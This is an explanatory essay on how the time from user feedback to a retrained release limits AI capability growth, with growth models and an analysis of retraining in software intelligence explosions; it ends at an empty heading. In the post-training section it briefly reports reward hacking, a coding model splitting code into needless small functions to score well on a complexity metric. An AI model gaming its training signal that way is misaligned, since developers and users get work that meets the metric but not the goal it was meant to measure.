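# How retraining time limits the growth of AI capability from deployment

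## How a deployed model's experience reaches its successor

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, a computer gives the model text and slightly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains this process for general readers. The developer then fixes the weights, tests the model and releases it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarizes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights don't change after release when people praise the model, correct it or give up on it.

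Records of how people use a model can shape the next one. Unless users opt out, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This creates a loop in which people use a model, the developer trains a new one on records of that use, and use of the new model supplies material for another round. The loop time is the time from when people use a model to the release of a model that has learned from that use. The gain per loop is the proportional improvement from one round on a stated measure, such as 5% more coding tasks completed. Growth compounds only when each gain makes the next one larger or quicker.

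If AI capability grows mainly by training new models on the experience of deployed ones, the time this takes limits how fast capability can grow. Some stages of the process are much easier to speed up than others.

### From a conversation to a release

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such loop. It describes 15 successive versions of a chat model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers the later stages for ChatGPT. The two companies carry out the steps in much the same order.

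The first delay is waiting for people to react. This can be short, as with one of Meta's signals, which was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The wait is longer in programming. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model, gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to slow as models take on longer background jobs and users check in only every few hours. A more capable model can therefore lengthen the first stage of its own retraining loop, although feedback on a finished job is also clearer than feedback on a single edit.

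Logging and privacy filtering then exclude much of this use from training. By default, OpenAI does not train on business data from its products or API, so even heavy use by a company normally adds nothing to the next model's training data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of its consumer plans choose whether their data is used for training, and did not apply to its commercial services. Anthropic limits training on user data to chats that people submit as feedback, chats flagged for breaking its usage policy, and chats whose owners have opted in. Meta's pipeline first removes unsafe or identifying material, then discards near-duplicates and rebalances the rest so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% are opening exchanges.

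A conversation may be used for training long after it takes place. With the user's permission, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?*. One training set can therefore mix last month's conversations with much older ones, so a single release can have many loop times, with the newest data giving the shortest.

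Raw conversations rarely show which answer was good, so the developer needs labels. Meta's annotators read logged conversations or chatted with the characters themselves, then ranked pairs of replies and rewrote bad ones. This takes working hours and is slower than collecting users' clicks, but Nie and colleagues found the clicks noisy even after heavy filtering and made the annotators' preferences their main signal.

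Annotators cannot judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Meta used a standard form, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. If two scores differ by d, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% for equal scores, about 73% for a difference of 1 and about 88% for a difference of 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then grade new answers in bulk without waiting for people, until the labels it was trained on go out of date.

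The model itself then goes through post-training, which is any training applied to a base model after its first large training run. It starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that a developer can test, release or train further. Meta first trained its checkpoint on examples of good replies, then made small corrections using pairs of better and worse replies. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals rate them, and the computer changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The time here is mostly spent on computing. A known hazard is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a coding model that splits its code into needlessly small functions because a complexity metric rewards them.

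The age of the data matters in this stage even when its facts are still current, because data from an older version of the model contains mistakes that the current version may no longer make and lacks mistakes it has since picked up. Data is on-policy when it is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained on it. Meta's data was only nearly on-policy. The model wrote fresh replies during reinforcement learning, but as the last turn of logged conversations whose earlier turns came from a deployed predecessor. Nie and colleagues relied on recent traffic and quick iteration to keep the data close to on-policy.

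Evaluation cannot begin until a candidate checkpoint exists. Meta compared candidates with the previous version using public benchmarks, side-by-side human judgements and reward-model scores on conversations held back from training. At OpenAI, experienced staff also spend time talking to each candidate, a practice the company calls "vibe checks".

Safety review adds one or more gates, which are tests or approvals that a new version must pass before release. Meta deployed only versions that had passed both automated tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI also tests whether its most advanced models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and brings in outside red-teamers. A gate can also come before internal use. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, before its own staff could use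 the model, so a failure would have delayed even the experience gained from staff use.

Both companies then run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Meta typically gave the new model to 10% of users and the old one to another 10%, and measured the results over one week. Faster chips do not shorten the test, because it measures a week of human behaviour. The release is quicker. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o began rolling out on a Thursday and had reached everyone by Friday.

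Many of these stages can run at the same time. The old version stays in service while its replacement is in training, so logging continues. Annotators can label this month's conversations while computers train on last month's, and researchers can prepare the next round's changes while reviewers test the current candidate. OpenAI develops many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. Within a round, some stages must wait for others. Annotators need conversations to label, reviewers need a candidate to test, and the A/B test can start only after the candidate has passed its safety checks. Overlap lets a developer start new rounds before old ones finish, but it does not shorten the time between a given conversation and the release that learns from it.

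### Release interval and loop time

The release interval is the time between two successive releases by one developer. It is easy to observe and can be far shorter than the loop time. For example, a hypothetical developer might release a model every six weeks, with the newest user data in each release being five months (about 22 weeks) old. In this example, model A is released in week 0.

| Release | Newest user data it contains | Has it learned from people's use of A? |
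|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 16 weeks before A's release | No |
| Week 12 | 10 weeks before A's release | No |
| Week 18 | 4 weeks before A's release | No |
| Week 24 | 2 weeks after A's release | Yes |

The developer makes almost nine releases a year. But 24 weeks pass before any model reflects what people did with A, and another 24 before one reflects what they did with that successor, so only about two full rounds fit in a year. Four rounds are under way at any time. If the developer hired more reviewers and released every three weeks, the number of releases would double, but each conversation would still take 22 weeks to reach one. More frequent releases do reduce the time finished work spends waiting for the next release date.

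Real release schedules show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all have training data that ends in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. That date describes the models' general knowledge, however, and training on user feedback may follow a different schedule.

European law now provides somewhat better evidence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires a developer to publish a summary of a model's training data by the time the model goes on sale in the Union. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives about May 2026 as the end of the company's web crawl, 6 August as the latest date for any data and 3 September as the release date. It also says that OpenAI may have trained the model on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.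 If these dates are accurate, the loop time is at least four weeks, since no conversation in the training set can be newer than 6 August.

They do not reveal how old the typical conversation was. The August material could be something else, such as the examples that OpenAI commissions from professionals. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the official template has a box for whether a developer used a type of data but none for how much. The AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), also objects to vague dates such as "some data was collected up to" a given day, and OpenAI's wording is close to that.

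### Four ways to change a system after release

How long the loop takes also depends on what the developer changes. Retraining from scratch means training a new base model. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model. The new model trains on old and new material together, so the new does not overwrite the old, but the developer must repeat the training for everything the previous model had already learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to repeating a whole driving course to learn parallel parking.

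Developers can spend less by keeping the base model and repeating only the post-training. Meta built its chat models on Llama 3.1, a base it already had, and OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. Training on new material can still damage old skills, so Meta mixed Llama 3.1's original post-training data into the new data to maintain the model's general performance.

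Developers can also make frequent small updates to the weights. Cursor, for example, releases a new version as often as every five hours. Taken further, this becomes continual learning, in which a model is repeatedly updated on new experience while keeping what it already knows. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new material. Developers can partly avoid this by freezing the base model and training only small added layers, but according to Transformer, this works for minor changes and not for large new skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that updates can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights as its skills, and that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Cursor still tests each version before deploying it, but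 if a model changed with every conversation, there would be no obvious time to test it.

The last option is to store notes outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, software has looked up a stored note and placed it in the model's input. Such notes can take effect in the next conversation, and deleting a bad one removes the problem. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts memory and revised instructions among the forms of learning already in use, because they are cheap and easy to inspect and reverse. However, the model has to process the same material again in every session, which uses compute. Notes do not complete the loop, because no new model has learned from them, but they make a slow loop matter less by letting some lessons take effect before the next release.

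### When loop time is the limit

Loop time limits growth if a shorter loop, with the same users, computers and staff, would make the model improve faster over a year. Suppose a developer halves the loop time and changes nothing else. Twice as many loops fit into the year, but each has half as many new conversations to learn from. If the gain per loop also halves, the model improves about as much over the year as it would have anyway, and the limit was the supply of feedback. This was a practical concern at Cursor, where Jackson and colleagues found that, even with on-policy data, the signal from users was so noisy that training needed large batches to show progress. A developer with few users would spend most of a short loop waiting for enough data.

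The quality of the training signal can also limit capability growth. When the reward measures the wrong thing, faster retraining produces unwanted behaviour sooner, and the remedy is better labels or slower review.

Capability also grows in ways that do not depend on public use. OpenAI credits its models' improvement to research breakthroughs as well as to real-world data. It used its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training material for GPT-6 Astra, which it could do without waiting for customers to react. The time it takes for user feedback to reach a release does not directly limit these gains, although training and review still take time.

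Loop time matters most when feedback is plentiful and reliable and each improvement depends on how people respond to the previous one. In that case, a developer cannot make up for a slow loop by running more rounds in parallel, because each round needs information that is only available once the previous round's model has reached users.

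## What growth rate a given loop time implies

If each round of the loop must wait for the previous one, growth over a year depends on how many rounds fit into it and how much each one adds. The simplest calculation assumes that every round raises capability by the same percentage. This works for loops of a year or a month but gives impossible results for very short ones.

### The same gain in every loop

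Let C(t) be a model's score on some measure after t years, g the gain per loop and T the loop time in years. Each loop multiplies the score by 1 + g, and t years contain t/T loops, so

C(t) = C(0) × (1 + g)^(t/T)

This is exponential growth. To compare different loops it helps to write the same curve as C(0) × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718 and r is the growth rate. The two forms agree when

r = ln(1 + g) / T

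where ln is the natural logarithm. A growth rate of r multiplies the score by e^r each year and doubles it every ln(2)/r years. With a gain of 5% per loop, a round number chosen for illustration, the results are as follows.

| Loop time | Loops in a year | Growth in a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.05 times | 14.2 years |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8 times | 14.2 months |
| 1 week | 52 | 12.6 times | 14.2 weeks |
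| 5 hours | 1,752 | about 10^37 times | 3 days |

Doubling always takes 14.2 loops, so the calendar time it takes is proportional to the loop time. The last row uses Cursor's shortest interval between versions of Composer, and the result is absurd because five hours of use cannot contain as many new lessons as a month of use. The gain per loop must therefore shrink as the loop gets shorter, and whether a shorter loop is worthwhile depends on how quickly it shrinks.

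Epidemiologists use the same formula for the spread of disease. If each case infects R others and every new infection follows the previous one by the same interval Tc, then R = e^(r·Tc), which is the formula above with R in place of 1 + g. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) gives figures for hepatitis C and the influenza of 1918. By this formula, each case of hepatitis C led to about 6.8 others, but an average of 20 years passed between one infection and the next, so cases doubled about every seven years. Each case of influenza led to at most 1.77 others, but the interval was under three days, so cases doubled every three and a half days. Unlike a virus, a retraining loop gains less per cycle when its cycles are shorter, because it has less time to collect data.

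### A fixed overhead in every loop

Suppose the loop has two parts. The developer first collects feedback for a period w, the window, and then spends a period c, the overhead, on training, testing, review and release. The overhead takes the same time however much data there is, so T = c + w. Let the gain be

g = k·w^β

where k is the gain from a window of one month, if w is in months, and β describes how quickly the returns diminish. If β = 1, twice as much data gives twice the gain. If β = 0.5, it takes four times as much data to double the gain. A value below 1 fits the two assumptions about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which are that more data always improves performance and that each addition eventually helps less than the one before. These are modelling assumptions, though, and do not give a value for β.

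When the gain is small, ln(1 + g) is close to g. The growth rate is then approximately

r = k·w^β / (c + w)

A longer window increases the gain but also makes each loop longer. To find the best compromise, set the derivative of r with respect to w to zero, which gives β·w^(β−1)·(c + w) = w^β. Dividing both sides by w^(β−1) leaves β(c + w) = w, so for β below 1

w = βc / (1 − β)

The best window is therefore proportional to the overhead. With β = 0.5 the two are equal, and a developer with a four-month overhead should collect data for four months. Putting this window back into the formula for r gives

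r = k·β^β·(1 − β)^(1−β)·c^(−(1−β))

All the factors before the last one are constant, so the growth rate r scales as c^(−(1−β)). With β = 0.5, r is proportional to 1/√c, so cutting the overhead c to a quarter doubles the growth rate. With β = 0.8, the same cut raises it by only 32%, because most of the value comes from the amount of data and little from the number of rounds.

The next table takes β = 0.5 and assumes that one month of data gives a gain of 5%.

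| Overhead | Best window | Loop time | Gain per loop | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 10% | 15% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 5% | 34% |
| 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2.4% | 85% |

The gain per loop falls from row to row, but yearly growth rises. A developer gets the full benefit only if it shortens the data-collection window as well as the overhead. If it cut its overhead from four months to one but still collected data for four months, it would grow by 26% a year instead of the 34% it would get by shortening both.

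As the overhead approaches zero, the formula gives unlimited growth, so it can't hold for every overhead. With β below 1, it assigns more gain to the first minutes of feedback than to any later minutes. But noisy feedback like Cursor's is useful only in large batches. Below some minimum window, halving the data more than halves the gain, so shorter loops slow growth.

The argument also assumes that diminishing returns start over with each release. This is reasonable if a new version makes new mistakes, since the first report of a mistake is more useful than the thousandth. But if users mostly report the same problems as before, returns keep diminishing from one release to the next, and releasing more often does not make the next conversation more useful.

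With β = 1 and negligible overhead, a shorter loop adds little growth. The formula reduces to r = k·w/w = k, so the window cancels out, and the only benefit is that gains compound earlier. If a year of data is worth a gain of 60%, yearly loops multiply the score by 1.60 in a year, monthly loops by 1.80 and weekly loops by 1.82, which is also the limit for continuous updating. The monthly figure is the same as in the first table because a month's share of 60% is 5%. The weekly figure in that table was 12.6 because the calculation assumed a full month's gain every week.

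Research on retraining also weighs overhead against benefit, but usually treats the overhead as a monetary cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) considers a model whose performance gradually falls as the world moves away from its training data. The best retraining schedule depends on the full cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and expected future performance. *The Challenger* (2025) combines learning curves with the costs of data and retraining to decide when new data justifies switching to a new model. A rich developer can afford to retrain more often, but money does little to shorten a one-week A/B test.

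### Continuous learning with a delay

So far the developer has run one round at a time. If rounds overlap as much as possible, new versions come out continuously and each one reflects experience that is τ years old. If x(t) is capability at time t and x′(t) is the speed at which it is improving, then

x′(t) = a·x(t − τ)

Here a is the rate at which experience turns into improvement. The equation assumes that improvement is proportional to the model's capability. Today's improvement depends on capability τ years ago, because the data came from people using that earlier model.

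To find the growth rate, try the solution x(t) = e^(rt). Its speed of change is r·e^(rt), so the equation becomes r·e^(rt) = a·e^(r(t−τ)). Dividing by e^(rt) gives

r = a·e^(−rτ)

The unknown r appears both inside and outside the exponential, and ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. Multiplying both sides by τ·e^(rτ) gives rτ·e^(rτ) = aτ, which has the form w·e^w = z. Mathematicians call the solution of that equation the Lambert W function, so W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z. Therefore rτ = W(aτ), and

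r = W(aτ) / τ

Corless and Jeffrey explain in *The Lambert W Function* that computers usually find W by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. For W(1), a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.571 and then to 0.567, which is correct to three decimals. They also note that W is used for equations in which change depends on past values.

Suppose a = 2 a year, so that capability would grow by e^2, or about 7.4 times a year, if lessons took effect immediately.

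| Delay | aτ | W(aτ) | Growth rate r | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 0.853 | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.567 | 1.13 | 3.1 times |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.352 | 1.41 | 4.1 times |
| 1 month | 0.167 | 0.144 | 1.73 | 5.6 times |
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 7.4 times |

A one-year delay reduces the growth rate by more than half. With a five-hour delay, capability grows by a factor of about 7.37 a year, compared with 7.39 with no delay, so shortening the delay further would make almost no difference. The first model gave a factor of 10^37 a year for the same five hours because it held the gain per loop constant. This model holds the amount learned per unit of time constant, so the growth rate cannot exceed *a*.

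*On stochastic differential equations with random delay* (Krapivsky, Luck and Mallick, 2011) analyses the same equation as a problem in physics. With a constant delay, growth is still exponential in the long run but slower. For very long delays the rate is approximately ln(aτ)/τ, so halving the delay nearly doubles the growth rate. Growth also fluctuates before it settles. Economists have studied the effect of a similar delay, the "time-to-build" before an investment becomes productive. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) finds that an economy with this delay also oscillates as it approaches steady growth. A growth rate measured soon after a developer changes its release process may therefore be misleading.

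The equation also gives an estimate of how much a known delay slows growth. Rearranging r = a·e^(−rτ) gives a = r·e^(rτ), where a is the growth rate without the delay. If a capability doubles every two years with a six-month delay, it grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and without the delay it would grow by a factor of 1.51. A capability that quadruples every year with the same delay would grow by a factor of 16 a year without it. The delay therefore slows fast growth much more than slow growth. These figures apply only if all the growth comes through the loop.

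The growth rate depends on the spread of data ages in a release as well as their average. If half of the experience takes two months to reach a release and half takes ten, growth at a = 2 is about 3.3-fold a year, compared with 3.1-fold when everything takes six months. Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that epidemics likewise grow faster when the intervals between successive infections vary than when they are all equal to the same mean. The early infections lead to further infections, which more than make up for the late ones. A developer could similarly benefit from a fast route for its most useful feedback, even if the rest of the data took longer.

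*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calculates the effect of spread-out investment delays in a fully automated economy. If a is the annual growth rate without delay, an average delay of 1/a (six months for a = 2) lowers the growth rate to about 62% of a. A fixed delay of the same length lowers it to W(1), or 57%, of a. The paper treats this reduction as safe to ignore because other quantities in its model are even more uncertain. That is sensible for a rough forecast of a whole economy, but the reduction still matters to someone choosing a retraining process, because at a = 2 the spread-out delay means growing by a factor of 3.4 a year instead of 7.4.

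A delay that keeps getting longer, for example because models take on longer jobs or need longer tests, slows growth more than a fixed delay does. Krapivsky and colleagues show that if the delay lengthens in proportion to the time elapsed, growth is slower than exponential. If a = 2 and the delay always equals half the time since the start, capability multiplies by 4.2 in the first year but by only 1.7 in the fifth. The delay reaches two and a half years by the end of that fifth year.

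### When one stage gets faster

The delay is a sum of stages, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as they were. If a stage takes up a share p of the loop and becomes s times faster, the new loop time is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

The loop cannot be shorter than T × (1 − p), however large s becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers apply to programs that only partly benefit from additional processors.

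In a 22-week loop, feedback and labelling might take 6 weeks, training 8, evaluation and safety review 6, and the A/B test and rollout 2. If the whole 22 weeks counts as the delay and a stays at 2, capability grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. If faster computers cut training time by 90%, the loop falls to 14.8 weeks and the growth factor rises to 3.9. Instant training would save less than another week and raise the factor to 4.0. Evaluation and review would then take up 43% of the loop, up from 27%, and halving their time would save three weeks and raise the factor to 4.3.

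The limit remains when stage lengths vary. For a disease with two stages of varying length, Wallinga and Lipsitch give the formula R = (1 + r/b₁)(1 + r/b₂), where 1/b₁ and 1/b₂ are the average stage lengths. If the first stage becomes instantaneous, the first factor becomes 1, and the growth rate is r = b₂(R − 1). If R stays the same, only a change to the second stage can then raise the growth rate.

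### What makes gains compound

These exponential curves all assume that improvement is proportional to the current level of capability. Otherwise, gains do not compound. If each weekly loop adds 5% of the original score, the score reaches 3.6 times its starting value after a year, compared with 12.6 times if each loop adds 5% of the current score, and the gap widens every year.

A more general equation is x′(t) = a·x(t − τ)^φ, where φ measures how strongly capability contributes to further improvement. When φ = 0, capability grows at a constant speed. When φ is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential, and when φ = 1 it is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. With φ = 2 and no delay, capability becomes infinite after a finite time, so the equation no longer describes anything real.

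A fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. During any period of length τ, the speed of improvement depends only on capabilities that the developer has already reached, so both speed and capability stay finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Krapivsky and colleagues study φ = 2 with random delays that can be arbitrarily short, and find that capability probably still becomes infinite, but later than it would without delay. Capability stays finite if every lesson must take some minimum time, such as the length of a mandatory test, but a long average delay is not enough.

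One way for a gain to increase the next one is to attract more users, who supply more data. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, describe a developer's stock of useful data, D, by the equation

D′ = ηQ − μD

where Q is the amount of use, η is the rate at which use becomes good training data and μ is the rate at which data loses its value as people's requests change. If use stays constant, the stock levels off at ηQ/μ. For instance, if data loses half its value each year, the stock can never exceed about 1.4 years' worth of collection. Use must keep growing for the stock to keep growing. A better model can win users from rivals, but a developer with a quarter of the market can at most quadruple its use this way. Zhang and Zhang are mainly concerned with when one developer pulls away from the others, which could happen without AI as a whole improving any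 faster.

A better model can also produce better training data. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this for an AI agent that operates software through its graphical interface. In each round, the current model attempts tasks, and its output goes into the training data for the next round. As the model improves, a larger proportion of its output is good enough to use as high-quality examples, which should accelerate growth, according to the report. But this proportion cannot exceed 100%, so if half of the attempts are already good, perfect attempts would only double the supply of good examples. For growth to keep compounding, the model must also move on to harder tasks, where its success rate is low again.

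*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) examines both increasing and diminishing returns to data. Firms in the model use records of past sales to predict the best way to make a product. When data is scarce, more of it can improve the product, which increases production and brings in still more data. Growth then accelerates if returns to ordinary capital diminish quickly enough, the cost of adapting to data is low, and demand is high. Under other conditions, returns diminish from the beginning.

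Returns to data diminish in the long run, because data can at best reduce prediction errors to zero, and some events are impossible to predict. Suppose the average squared error is 1.0, of which 0.2 comes from pure chance, and each doubling of the effective stock of data halves the rest. The error then falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three doublings, and never below 0.2. Each doubling requires as much new information as the firm already had. Many scores for AI models have a similar ceiling. A model that completes 60% of the tasks in a test cannot keep improving its score by 5% per loop, because the eleventh loop would take it past 100%.

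If a model loses a fraction d of its usefulness each year as the world changes, the delay equation becomes x′(t) = a·x(t − τ) − d·x(t). Growth is zero when a = d, whatever the delay, so capability grows if a is greater than d and shrinks if it is smaller. The ratio a/d has the same role as the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Loop time affects only how fast capability grows or shrinks. With a = 2 and d = 1, capability multiplies by 2.7 each year without delay, by 1.7 with a six-month delay and by 1.5 with a one-year delay. A developer whose model is becoming less capable cannot reverse the decline by shortening the delay, unless faster releases also make the feedback more informative.

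In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data can sustain growth if firms use it for research and development. Each improvement then builds on existing technology, and better data allows a larger next step. If the steps are proportional to existing technology, growth can be exponential. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that this works only if information from transactions can lead to discoveries that sustain growth. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether users' conversations help its developer find better ways to train models, or only help the next version give the answers users already wanted.

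## Growth models in which AI must be retrained

AI systems could also help find better ways to train models, without waiting for users' conversations. If they did all of a developer's research, each better model would be a better researcher, and progress could keep speeding up on a fixed supply of computers. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion, where "software" covers algorithms, training data and every other source of progress except additional computing power. One objection is that a better training method does not improve the AI researchers until someone has trained a new model with it, which can take months.

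In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it. Davidson describes the paper as a rough research note. He estimates the slowdown in two ways and gets very different answers, about 20% and about threefold.

### From five doublings to six

Software doubles, roughly, when a developer can get twice as much AI work from the same computers. Let N be the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means rapid acceleration. Davidson's median estimate, ignoring retraining, is N = 5, but N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. With N = 5, if software takes a month to double at first, then after five doublings it takes about two weeks.

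Davidson then divides each cycle of progress into research and training. To double the pace of the cycle, a developer must halve the time each takes. Five doublings halve the research time but do not shorten training, because developers normally use more efficient training to get a more capable model from the same computation. But the developer can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The pace of the cycle therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five. If research takes 12 months and training takes 3, six doublings shorten the cycle from 15 months to 7.5.

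This increase from five to six lengthens the explosion by about 20%, because the total duration is proportional to N, the number of software doublings it takes for the pace to double. If software first doubles in time T, it becomes infinite after N·T/ln 2. In an extreme scenario with N = 1, retraining raises N to 2 and the explosion takes twice as long. Real software would reach some limit before then, but infinity is a convenient end point for the calculation. Capability can become infinite in this model because the retraining delay keeps shrinking, whereas a fixed delay would keep it finite, as the previous section explained.

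### A simulation with a 100-day training run

Davidson's spreadsheet model begins when a developer has just trained an AI that can do all the developer's research. The training run took 100 days and 10^29 arithmetic operations. The developer then uses half of the computing power from that run to find better algorithms and half to train the existing model further. For comparison, a second spreadsheet assumes that all the computing power goes to research and that every improvement takes effect immediately.

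After 60 days, better algorithms make each training operation as effective as four of the original ones. But the model has already had 100 days of full-power training, so training at half power changes it slowly at first. Measured in operations of the original efficiency, its total training is 1.6 times the starting amount after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (These figures come from the spreadsheet. Davidson's text gives larger multiples for days 100 and 200.) The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to this total, so each improvement speeds up the next.

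In Davidson's main example, software becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. The results for other values and for an initial training run of 30 days are as follows.

| N | Initial time for software to double | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
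| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers find large gains that need no retraining.

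The two methods disagree mainly because they start from different training times. The simple calculation halves training time whenever the pace of progress doubles, so a three-month run would take about nine days once progress was ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet starts with progress already ten times as fast but training still at 100 days. It therefore suits a sudden breakthrough in automated research, while the simple calculation suits a gradual speedup in which developers shorten their runs along the way.

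In the spreadsheet, retraining also uses half of the research computing power. That alone would double the length of the explosion from 5 months to 10, which is as long as it takes with a 30-day first run. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from a shortage of computing power, which a developer with more money could reduce, rather than from waiting for a run to finish.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) later added retraining to a larger simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, then repeated the runs with N + 1 in place of N to account for retraining. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 56% without the adjustment and 57% with it. For ten years of progress, the chance was 17% without it and 19% with it. The adjustment slows acceleration,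 but it also slows deceleration, because a developer whose progress is slowing can let training runs lengthen again. Davidson and Houlden consider at most one significant figure reliable, so the small increases do not show that retraining makes such rapid progress more likely.

Davidson and Houlden's results are less reassuring about sudden breakthroughs than they look. At the median starting speed, software doubles every 11 days, so eight doublings would pass during a three-month training run. Their estimate of the starting speed includes training time, which works only if runs have become much shorter by then or developers can keep updating an existing model. Their median settings also make each doubling only about 3% quicker than the one before. This corresponds to N = 20, although they give 5 as their rough median. Adding one doubling to 20 makes little difference.

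### How far training time can shrink

Davidson's simple calculation treats research and training as happening one after the other. In practice, research continues during a training run, so the slowdown should be smaller. Some slowdown remains because the AI researchers working during the run are still copies of the old model.

A more doubtful assumption is that a run needing half the computation takes half the time. This requires the developer to keep all its computers busy on a smaller job. Training is a long sequence of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, so extra computers help only up to a point. In reinforcement learning, a model that needs eight hours to attempt a task cannot receive its reward any sooner. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread training over enough computers.

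Some improvements need no new training run. Better prompts, better tools and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run, can take effect almost immediately. Davidson thinks the same may be true of fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. The retraining spreadsheet omits all of these, so with N = 3 the duration would probably fall between 5 and 16 months.

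The spreadsheet also makes the optimistic assumption that developers can keep adding training to one model. A developer that retrained from scratch would lose the first 100 days of training. Davidson mentions a version of the spreadsheet, built by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, that requires retraining from scratch, but does not give its results. Going by Davidson's own figures, a fresh run started on day 60, with that day's algorithms and half the computing power, would take 50 days just to match the original model. By then the continuously trained model would have had more than 2.5 times the original amount of training. The loss matters less later, when the first 100 days are a small part of the total.

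### What carries over to learning from users

Davidson's argument applies to any stage of the loop that better software can shorten, including training and probably much automated testing, but not to the time users take to react. Doubling the efficiency of a training method can halve the length of a training run, but it will not help customers notice a mistake in their accounts any sooner.

Better learning methods can shorten the collection window by reducing the amount of feedback a model needs, but they cannot shorten the wait between an answer and its consequences. The next table adds two months of waiting for users to the earlier example of twelve months of research and three months of training.

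| Times research and training have halved | Cycle without users | Cycle with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 3.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 4 | 0.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 | 0.2 months | 2.2 months |

After six halvings, the cycle without users runs 64 times as fast as it did at the start, while the cycle with users runs less than eight times as fast and can never exceed 8.5 times its starting speed.

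A developer with a limited number of rounds can still gain more from each one. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) makes this point about research in general. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Research could still become more than twice as productive if AI chose much better experiments. Similarly, a better AI researcher could enter stronger candidates into each A/B test. This would help least with problems nobody thought to look for until users ran into them.

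In Davidson's analysis, AI researchers get their feedback from experiments on the developer's own computers. The analysis therefore describes how capability could grow without the deployment loop, and does not estimate how fast it could grow through that loop. Davidson and Houlden also leave out any pause for people to understand new developments, check that they are safe or assess legal risks.

### Updating the weights every day

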